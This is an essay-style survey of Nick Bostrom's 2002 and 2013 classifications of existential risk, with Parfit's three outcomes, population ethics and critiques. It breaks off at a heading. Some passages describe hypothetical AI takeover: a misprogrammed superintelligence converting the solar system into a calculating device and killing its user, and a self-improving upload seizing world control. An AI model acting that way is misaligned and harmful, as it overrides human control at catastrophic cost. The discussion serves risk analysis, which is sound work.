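# Bostrom's classes of existential risk and the labels that followed, from s-risks to i-risks

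## How the badness of a catastrophe is measured

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom had introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). The definition would probably include a world in which people live on for a million years under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Because it covers such different outcomes, Bostrom sorted them into classes. Other writers have added classes for futures full of suffering or empty of purpose, and some have proposed sorting catastrophes on a different principle. Nearly all of these schemes depend on a judgement of how bad an outcome would be, and that judgement has several parts.

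### Scope, severity and probability

In 2002 Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is the number of people at risk, and severity, which he called "intensity", is how badly the event would affect each of them.

A fatal car crash has the smallest possible scope, one person, and for that person the severity could hardly be higher. A genocide is just as final, but its scope is a whole people. A world war fought with conventional weapons affects most of humanity, yet Bostrom classed it as an "endurable" risk, along with global recessions, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that such a war could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. Severity therefore depends on whose fate is being judged, and calling a risk existential means judging its severity for humanity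 as a whole.

By 2013 Bostrom had extended scope to cover time as well, so it could include harm to many generations or to almost all future ones. This matters because most of the people a catastrophe could affect may not exist yet.

Probability here means the confidence a reasonable observer would have given the available evidence. In Bostrom's example, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom likewise counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people deciding whether to proceed could not yet rule out the disaster.

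Size and likelihood are usually combined by multiplying them. Baum (2009), reviewing the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the general definition of risk as probability times magnitude. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, good and bad, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue service has one helicopter, which can either save 10 people on a small boat for certain or fly to a sinking ferry with a 5% chance of saving 400. The expected number of lives saved is 10 for the boat and 20 for the ferry (0.05 × 400), so expected value favours the ferry, even though the helicopter will save no one there nineteen times out of twenty. Not everyone accepts expected value as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses it for concreteness and invites readers who prefer another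 decision theory to substitute their own measure.

Bostrom applied the multiplication to the entire human future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living roughly a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives. An action that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, then has an expected value of at least 100 million lives. With space settlement and minds that run on computers, Bostrom's estimate of the possible lives rises to 10⁵², and the expected value rises in proportion.

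The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on that first large number. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. If only those people count, the same tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth 82 lives. The difference between 82 and 100 million depends entirely on whether future people count, and how.

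### Parfit's three outcomes

Bostrom's calculation rests on an older idea. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people and leave some 82 million alive. Probably nobody would dispute that peace is the best outcome and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the death of everyone.

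Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, a claim psychologists have since tested. Measured in deaths, that difference is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit nevertheless believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. If that possible history were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take about 0.4 seconds. Both wars would kill billions of people, but only the war without survivors would also prevent the rest of that history.

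This reasoning assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild, which Parfit did not spell out in the passage. If they and their descendants instead lived at subsistence level until the planet became uninhabitable, the 99% war would also destroy most of what made the future worth having, and the difference between that war and extinction would shrink. Much of the later work on classification starts from this possibility.

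Parfit thought two very different groups would share the conclusion. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would say that the destruction of mankind would vastly reduce the happiness that could have existed. The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world community. Extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would probably come in future centuries.

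The agreement is useful to anyone who wants to argue that extinction is uniquely bad without first persuading the audience to accept utilitarianism. But it is limited. Suppose trillions of people lived contentedly for millions of years but never again discovered, composed or reformed anything. A classical utilitarian could call that future a triumph, while a believer in ideal goods might consider it nearly as great a loss as extinction, so they would classify it differently.

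### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the risk that humanity dies out. Existential risk is broader, because it also covers outcomes in which humanity, or whatever succeeds it, survives with its prospects permanently ruined. Greaves gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people at any one time, though humanity doesn't end any sooner. The definition of existential risk includes the word "premature" because, as Greaves points out, the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could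 guide a decision.

Global catastrophic risk, the widest and loosest of the terms, means a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports two thresholds in use. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. The influenza of 1918, which killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of humanity, meets the first threshold but not the second. Parfit's 99% war would be a global catastrophe by either threshold, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered fully.

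Writers often treat "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as the same thing. ÓhÉigeartaigh does so knowingly, and harmlessly, in a review confined to what could kill everyone. In December 2022, Congress wrote this narrow meaning into law: the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk in American law, although it could presumably still count as a global catastrophic one. Confusing the terms matters when estimates are quoted without their definitions. A reader who mistakes an estimate of extinction for an estimate of existential catastrophe will leave out every future in which people survive but lose their prospects.

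*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends using the word "extinction" wherever a writer means extinction. It also distinguishes an existential catastrophe, meaning the event or outcome itself, from the existential risk that it will happen. As an example of confusing the two, it cites two researchers who gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They must have meant an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of one.

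### What would be lost

How much value a catastrophe destroys depends on what would have been good about the future it prevented. Bostrom acknowledged that the 2013 figures assume that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Each assumption is open to challenge, and much of the argument belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people.

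On the total view, the better outcome is the one with more total well-being. The online introduction *Population Ethics* illustrates this with a world of 100 people at well-being level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of well-being, so the two are equally good. This view implies that adding a happy person improves the world, and that losing 10¹⁶ possible people would be an enormous loss. It also implies that, for any world of wonderful lives, some vastly larger world would be better even if every life in it were barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and it remains the best-known objection to the total view.

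The philosopher Jan Narveson took the opposite view in a 1967 paper, and later summed it up in a slogan that Pummer quotes in *Adding Happy People*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Pummer notes that new people may well be good for those already here. The harder question is whether their happy lives make the world better apart from any such effects.

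Narveson's neutrality fits naturally with person-affecting views, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Nothing can be worse for people who never exist. On a strict version of such a view, the difference between Parfit's 99% war and the death of everyone is therefore only what the last 82 million people lose, and the ordinary ranking that Parfit rejected is right. Greaves says only that it is less clear what a person-affecting approach implies about extinction, which is fair because these views come in many versions. A problem for them is that if nobody is better or worse off for coming into existence, there seems to be no objection to creating someone whose whole life will be agony, and almost everyone thinks there is one. A philosopher who thinks that a life of agony is a reason against creating someone, but that a happy life is no reason in favour,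 will worry much more about a future full of misery than about an empty one.

A separate dispute is whether happiness can make up for suffering, and at what rate. If the two are weighted equally, a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering has a net value of +950, far better than extinction, which counts as zero. If each unit of suffering counts thirty times as much as a unit of happiness, the same future has a net value of −500, and extinction would be preferable.

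Some views allow no exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how to reach a similar conclusion from premises that seem fairly innocuous. Suppose that any number of happy lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are just barely not worth living, and that some number of lives spent in torment is worse than any number of those barely bad lives. Given a few structural assumptions (such as that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), it follows that even one sufficiently tormented life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. No amount of happiness can therefore compensate for adding that one life to the world.

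Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and considers its apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. The threshold for torment might be so low that perhaps no one will ever cross it, which would soften the conclusion. A ranking of outcomes also does not by itself determine what anyone should do, so there may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on sums of welfare. Still, the argument makes it hard to dismiss such views as mere pessimism, because rejecting them means giving up a premise that most people would have accepted before seeing the conclusion.

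Both disputes assume a zero point, a level of well-being that separates lives worth living from lives that are not. If a whole world could fall below it, some futures are worse than extinction, and a classification that treats the end of humanity as the worst outcome has no proper place for them. Otherwise, extinction is about as bad as things get. In 2002 Bostrom acknowledged part of this difficulty, noting that counting extinction as a disaster implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not being alive, and that if not existing were better, humanity's voluntary disappearance should not count as a disaster. In 2013 he instead defined existential catastrophe to include every premature extinction, and left open whether a given one would be bad, all things considered. It might even be beneficial if it forestalled another existential catastrophe that was certain to come and would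 have been worse.

Greaves notes that some people have another reason to doubt that human extinction would be bad, namely that humans harm other species. Greaves suggests that even these people would probably want a concept of existential catastrophe, and would include a permanent totalitarian takeover in it, but they would need a benchmark other than extinction.

Bostrom presented the 2013 classes as a way to draw attention to kinds of existential risk that people had overlooked because they were preoccupied with extinction. A classification can also divide work among researchers, define what a survey or forecast measures, or rank outcomes by how bad they are. A scheme that does one of these well may do another badly. For example, sorting dangers into pandemics, wars and asteroids makes it easy to identify the relevant experts, but doesn't show which of the resulting futures would be worst.

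## Bostrom's 2002 scheme of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper began as a talk in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. When he announced the draft in the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote that it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The published version kept that emphasis but starts with more familiar misfortunes.

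### Six kinds of risk

Bostrom drew a grid with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of severity (endurable and terminal). At the personal level, the theft of a car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and the terminal box contains only an X, for existential risk.

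Bostrom used "terminal" for any outcome that destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. A terminal outcome could be non-fatal, such as severe brain damage or a life sentence for one person, or permanent enslavement for a group. The 2002 definition of existential risk applies the same idea to everyone. It covers disasters that would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 version added the words "premature" and "desirable".

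At the global level, whether a disaster counts as endurable or terminal usually depends on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, though extremely horrible, but a similar regime that ruled the world for ever would be an existential risk. He also thought a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities under attack without being an existential risk, whereas an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been one.

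### Is genocide only a local risk?

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that the grid makes genocide local by definition, and therefore never existential. The chapter argues that people who commit genocide are trying to remake the human condition permanently, by removing some ways of being human and imposing new rules on those who remain. It cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and described concentration camps as the laboratories for it. Permanently narrowing what humans can be seems very close to Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk.

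The chapter also disputes Bostrom's claim that human-made existential risks began with the atomic bomb. It quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and cultural disintegration.

Part of this criticism rests on a misreading of the grid. The chapter suggests that Bostrom treats mass violence as endurable, but he classed genocide as terminal, citing the annihilation of several Native American nations. "Local" refers only to the size of the population directly affected. His definition also allows for Arendt's fear, since a genocidal regime that gained permanent control of the world would be an existential catastrophe.

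Some of Bostrom's wording is harder to defend. He wrote that even the worst disasters so far, including both world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole. He acknowledged that they were tragic for the people immediately affected but said, without giving figures, that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

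The deeper disagreement is about what humanity's potential consists of. If it is mainly the number and quality of future lives, the destruction of one people leaves most of it intact, however terrible the crime. But every genocide permanently destroys some of that potential if the variety of peoples, languages and ways of life is a large part of it. Even then, a critic using Bostrom's definition would have to show that the loss was drastic for humanity as a whole.

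Where the boundary lies also affects how neglected the subject appears. Bostrom complained in 2002 that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks, and in 2013 he made a similar comparison with dung beetles. When the critics searched the Scopus database in March 2020, dung beetles did have far more papers than human extinction (2,103 against 100), but genocide had 7,166.

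### The four classes

Bostrom took the names of his classes from a poem and a physics book, but he did not use the words in their physical sense. T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men" (1925) closes with the world ending "Not with a bang but a whimper". The philosopher John Earman had used all four words in the title of a 1995 book on general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*. According to Callender's (1998) review, the book is about the stranger possibilities that Einstein's theory allows, such as time travel and singularities, where spacetime breaks down. Density and temperature become infinite at the big bang, while cosmologists use "whimper" for a singularity at which physical quantities stay well behaved.

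Bostrom's definitions depend on "posthumanity", meaning a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours.

In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. Bostrom ranked eleven possible causes roughly by probability, offering the order as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate release of bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere first. He thought they would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, which would leave a dangerous period before the defence existed. Nuclear war came second, an asteroid or comet impact tenth, and runaway global warming last. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, came fourth. In Bostrom's example, someone asks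 it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

In a *crunch*, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. The survivors of a collapse might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and stop technological progress, using surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Or the transition to posthumanity might be too difficult, which Bostrom called "technological arrest". He considered crunches much less likely than bangs and advised against letting them dominate thinking about existential risk unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

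Under the crunch class, people could live well for millions of years and still suffer an existential disaster, only because they stayed human. *Endgame Philosophy* calls this audacious. Bostrom accepted it, and wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil. But this claim is true simply because he had already defined the failure to develop technology as a disaster, so it gives no independent reason to want posthumanity.

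In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". One of Bostrom's scenarios starts with an upload, a mind transferred from a brain to a computer. If the upload could make itself more intelligent, and each new version was better at making further improvements, it might quickly become far more powerful than anyone else. It could then stop others from uploading and arrange the world to suit its own preferences. Bostrom's other examples are a superintelligence with faulty goals and a repressive world government. He thought shrieks had a substantial probability. He admitted that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable, but he expected these examples to qualify under most reasonable interpretations of "desirable".

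In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, or achieves only a minuscule fraction of what it could have. Bostrom's main example is evolution among uploads and machine intelligences, which could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change the population very quickly. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would be at a disadvantage. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned, but their share of the total would shrink. Otherwise they might die out, and the activities that replaced theirs might not involve consciousness.

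A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not. Bostrom therefore suggested that the only solution might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. But he also named a world government as one of the causes of crunches and shrieks. Although he described the argument as a suggestive narrative, not a proof, he thought it should weigh heavily in long-term planning because the process could be impossible to stop once it had begun.

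Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the combined probability of the four classes below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no time limit or separate figures for each class. The evidence he discussed included the absence of visible alien civilisations, which suggests that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation spreading through space is extremely improbable. That step could still lie ahead of humanity. He thought that even a probability of about 1% would justify very serious attention.

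Bostrom also described estimating the danger more directly, by giving each specific kind of disaster a probability, adding the probabilities, and subtracting the total from one to get the chance of avoiding them all. This works only if the list does not count the same future twice and each probability allows for the disasters that might come first. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a bang, and a 10% chance of a whimper if no bang occurs. The total risk is then 28%, not 30%, because the whimper can happen only in the remaining 80% of cases.

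### Where the classes overlap

Badly programmed superintelligence appears under both bangs and shrieks. In Moore's (2016) popular account of the scheme, the machine destroys humanity outright in the bang, while in the shriek people live on in misery under its perpetual rule. Because the outcomes differ, listing the cause under both classes does not count the same future twice.

The first outcome is less clearly a bang. The machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life arguably still exists after it has killed everyone. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and concluded that this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. (The footnote contrasts a shriek with a "whimper", but it belongs to the list of crunches, so he probably meant "crunch".) By that reasoning,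 a sufficiently capable machine that turned the solar system into a calculator would also be a shriek.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Existential Risk*, which still presents the four classes, has the same difficulty. It says that the replacement of humans by intelligent machines might not be an existential catastrophe, depending partly on the machines' quality of life, but it lists unfriendly AI as a bang.

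The class of a repressive world government depends on when it takes power. A regime that takes power before posthumanity and halts technological progress causes a crunch. One that rules a posthuman world and permits only a small part of the good things it could contain is a shriek. The same regime could therefore fall into either class, even if the value lost was similar.

Bostrom classed conquest by aliens as a whimper mainly because it would be slow. He imagined humanity meeting hostile aliens in the distant future, after it had spread between galaxies, so destroying it would take a long time. He gave the same reason for including a collapse of the vacuum set off by alien physics experiments, in which an expanding bubble destroys all matter in its path. If human experiments caused the same collapse soon, he would class it as a bang. Conquest fits poorly with his definition of a whimper,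 which describes a civilisation that "evolves" in a bad direction. He also excluded the eventual exhaustion of the universe's resources from the whimpers because humanity could by then have realised a good part of its potential, but an intergalactic civilisation might have done so too before the aliens arrived.

These cases are awkward because Bostrom defined the classes by different features:

| Class | Stage of development | Speed | What remains |
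|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Any | Relatively sudden | No Earth-originating intelligent life |
| Crunch | Short of posthumanity | Any | Human life in some form |
| Shriek | Posthumanity | Any | A very narrow part of what is possible and desirable |
| Whimper | Posthumanity | Gradual | Little or nothing of what people value |

Some futures don't fit anywhere in the table. If birth rates fell so low that humanity died out over two thousand years without ever becoming posthuman, the extinction would be too slow for a bang. It also wouldn't be a crunch, which requires survivors, or a shriek or whimper, which happen only after posthumanity. Bostrom mentioned a gradual loss of human fertility, but he left it off his list of bangs because he thought it too unlikely, not because it was slow.

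The classes also do not rank outcomes by how bad they are. Moore describes whimpers as essentially the best case among existential threats, yet Bostrom's definition includes the complete disappearance of everything people value. Shrieks vary even more. They can range from a disappointing future to one worse than extinction, since Bostrom noted that a world shaped by one selfish upload could be "worse than worthless". His 2013 classes are instead based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does.

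### When delay is a disaster

Whether a future is a shriek depends on what is desirable, so an apparently good future can count as a shriek if the interests of people now alive carry enough weight. Many of them want to avoid death and have the chance to become posthuman. If their presence is a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable, a delay that outlasts nearly all of them is a shriek. Bostrom's example was a smooth transition to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years later. Almost everyone alive in 2002 would miss it without a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread use of cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. He added in a footnote that about 150,000 people were dying every day. On this view, those deaths, roughly 55 million a year, were already part of a potentially existential disaster.

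If all future people count equally, the same delay hardly matters, since eighty years is less than a ten-millionth of the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. In 2002 Bostrom did not choose between the two views, saying that defining "desirable" around existing people raised a profound problem about value that he would not try to resolve.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only people who already exist. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. Suppose the only choice is to launch the superintelligence now or never, and launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. If the superintelligence could extend the average remaining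 life only to 60 years, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

The choice changes if waiting gives researchers time to make the machine safer. Bostrom found that the best delay in that case was usually no more than a few years, unless the initial danger was very high and safety work progressed slowly. He left calculations that include future generations for later work. For someone who counts those generations equally, a 97% chance of extinction would be an enormous existential risk, and waiting eighty years to reduce it would be a very small sacrifice.

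## Bostrom's 2013 scheme of extinction, stagnation, flawed realisation and ruination

Bostrom (2011) announced an improved classification in *The concept of existential risk* and published its final form two years later. The new classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, rather than on whether it becomes posthuman, as the earlier ones did. Technological maturity is the point at which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Bostrom supposed that a mature civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build minds far more intelligent than any person. A civilisation would count as mature even if it had done none of this, as long as it could quickly develop the technology once it decided to.

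"Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. It would include descendants too altered to interbreed with people today, and machines that replaced the people who made them. Bostrom saw no reason to think that what matters is biological species. He added that permanently losing the chance to transform human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

### The classes and their subclasses

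*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth remains habitable, but Bostrom thought this far from certain, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes. The new species might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value. He therefore counted human extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though a successor species would also be intelligent life from Earth.

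In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. This can happen in three ways:

- In an *unrecovered collapse*, civilisation loses much of its technology and economic capacity and never regains them. Bostrom expected survivors to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so a believable story of this kind has to explain why they would not. Some critical resource might be gone, the human gene pool might have degenerated, or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation that nobody could make the world forget.
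- In *plateauing*, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. A stable world regime might block new technology and use surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to stay in power.
- In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls and recovers over and over until humanity finally dies out.

Bostrom found the last of these hard to explain. The cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to return after every recovery, whatever the survivors had learned. Long sequences are also improbable. If each cycle had a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance of twenty in a row would be about 12%. And if many cycles were normal, it would be odd for people today to be living in the first.

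*Flawed realisation* covers futures in which humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" Bostrom meant that only a small part of the possible value could ever be realised, and by "irremediably" that nobody could feasibly fix this. In one form, *unconsummated realisation*, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines have replaced biological intelligence but have no conscious experience. It might be immensely rich and capable, yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", with no one to enjoy the wealth. In less extreme versions, there is some consciousness, but far less than the same resources could have supported, or minds are much less happy than they could have been. Minds might even be very happy, but without something else crucial to a good future.

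An *ephemeral realisation* starts well but cannot last. Humanity might miss its best chance to form a singleton and reach maturity already divided into factions that are bound to drift apart. This could lead to wars, wasteful competition among machine intelligences, or a race to settle space in which the competitors use up the resources they are racing for.

In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them. It differs from an ephemeral realisation in that the decline was not inevitable from the start. This distinction may be difficult to apply. If a mature civilisation began with an even chance of destroying itself, and did so, Bostrom's definitions do not make clear whether its starting position was flawed or it was unlucky.

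Bostrom included subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, since people today can influence what happens after maturity only by getting humanity there in good condition. He thought its probability might be low because a disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation with many self-sufficient colonies, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats. The main danger might be aliens or, if the universe is a simulation, whoever is running it.

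### How the old classes fit the new ones

The 2002 classes correspond roughly to those of 2013, with several exceptions:

| 2002 class | Nearest 2013 class | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | A machine that kills everyone and then reaches maturity is a flawed realisation |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Stagnation also includes enhanced, long-lived posthumans who never reach maturity |
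| Shriek | Flawed realisation, usually unconsummated | A posthuman tyranny that stops short of maturity is a case of stagnation |
| Whimper | Ephemeral realisation or subsequent ruination | A civilisation that never achieves more than a tiny fraction of its potential is an unconsummated realisation |

Bostrom no longer used speed to define any class, which closed one of the gaps in the earlier scheme. If birth rates fell until humanity died out over two thousand years, this would now count as human extinction. The superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device belongs under flawed realisation if it counts as intelligent life from Earth and reaches maturity. This makes the name "human extinction" misleading, because every human being could die without the outcome falling into that class.

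"Technological arrest", which Bostrom classed as a crunch in 2002, may no longer count as a catastrophe under the 2013 scheme. The 2002 term covered cases in which the transition to posthumanity proved too difficult. In 2013 Bostrom defined maturity relative to what is feasible, so if posthumanity turned out to be physically impossible, a society of ordinary humans at the limit of possible technology would have reached maturity.

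In 2002 a delay of eighty years could count as a shriek, but in the 2013 paper Bostrom described even several million years as a "brief" delay. Because nothing travels faster than light, a newly mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain, so how efficiently it used them later would matter much more than how soon it began. Bostrom argued that people concerned only with particular individuals should also take this long view, because mature technology could give those individuals almost unlimited lives. That would not help anyone who died before maturity arrived, and the interests of those people had made an eighty-year delay look like a disaster.

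### Classes that need a value judgement

Bostrom considers the criteria for extinction and stagnation purely descriptive, and those for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination partly normative. People who disagree about what makes life good could still agree that humanity had died out or that its technology had stopped improving, but they might not agree that a mature civilisation was dismally flawed. For example, someone who cares a great deal about wild animals might consider a future flawed if humanity could relieve their suffering but never did.

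Bostrom thought the normative classes were still useful despite this. Some futures are easy to judge without a theory, just as anyone can tell that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy. He expected general agreement that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with powerful technology lying unused, would be a dismal failure.

The descriptive classes also do not quite match the definition of existential risk. Suppose ten billion people live long and happy lives on Earth for a billion years, but humanity never reaches technological maturity. This is permanent stagnation by definition, but it drastically destroys humanity's potential for *desirable* development only if a mature civilisation would have been much better. Bostrom thought it would be, because mature technology would create more value from each unit of matter and energy and give access to far more of both. That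 is persuasive if value grows with the number of good lives. But someone who cares mainly about how well people live, rather than how many there are, could reasonably call the stagnant world a success.

Bostrom had defined extinction and stagnation without reference to value, so he could not say that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. He argued instead that many moral views would oppose them. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Others might think that each generation has a duty to pass on what it inherited. Bostrom also noted a dissenter, James Lenman, who argued that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it is not too soon.

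People may also be mistaken about what is good. To show why this matters, Bostrom imagined an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. Someone who was unsure whether biodiversity has value in itself, but certain that losing it would do no good, would have a reason to prevent the event. He also imagined a completely reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would face an existential risk, because they might choose a future that only seemed best.

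This led Bostrom to recommend keeping options open. People may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so they should try to put their descendants in a position to recognise and pursue them. Those descendants would need better judgement, more ability to cooperate, greater technological power, and uncorrupted values. Bostrom thought humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state, and he compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Burning less fuel might keep the rocket hovering for longer, but it would still crash when the fuel ran out, so it should use enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity.

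Extinction closes every option, whereas a surviving civilisation could still decide to end itself. Bostrom accepted this, writing in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured it. But the argument for survival holds only if future people will probably use their power well, because a surviving civilisation could also fill the universe with misery.

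### The enlarged grid

In 2013 Bostrom also expanded his grid to include trans-generational harm, which affects humanity for many generations, and pan-generational harm, which affects all or almost all future generations. He added "imperceptible" as a level of severity and replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
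|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risk) |
| Trans-generational | One species of beetle lost | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

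The new rows separate how long a harm lasts from how badly it affects those who suffer it. In 2002 Bostrom had classed a ten-year Reich as endurable because humanity would outlast it. In the 2013 grid, a short-lived global tyranny is crushing but not existential, because it does not last long enough to blight all future generations.

Bostrom extended both axes beyond the cells he had filled, adding "(cosmic)" to scope and "(hellish)" to severity. He explained both labels in note 6. A catastrophe of cosmic scope would destroy not only humanity's future but also the potential for intelligent or self-aware beings to arise anywhere in the universe that events on Earth could ever affect. The kind of vacuum collapse he discussed in 2002 would presumably qualify. Hellish severity applies to conditions that are much worse than death or never existing according to some theories of value, and his example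 was a horrible incurable disease. He wrote that the paper would not explore these possibilities. Research on s-risks later focused mainly on the hellish end of the scale.

Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity, so they include hellish futures, but none of the four classes separates these from the rest. A galaxy full of torment and a galaxy full of mildly contented people who waste most of its energy could both be unconsummated realisations. Bostrom described the other three classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. This is plausible for futures with little value, but some futures could be worse than extinction.

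### Maxipok

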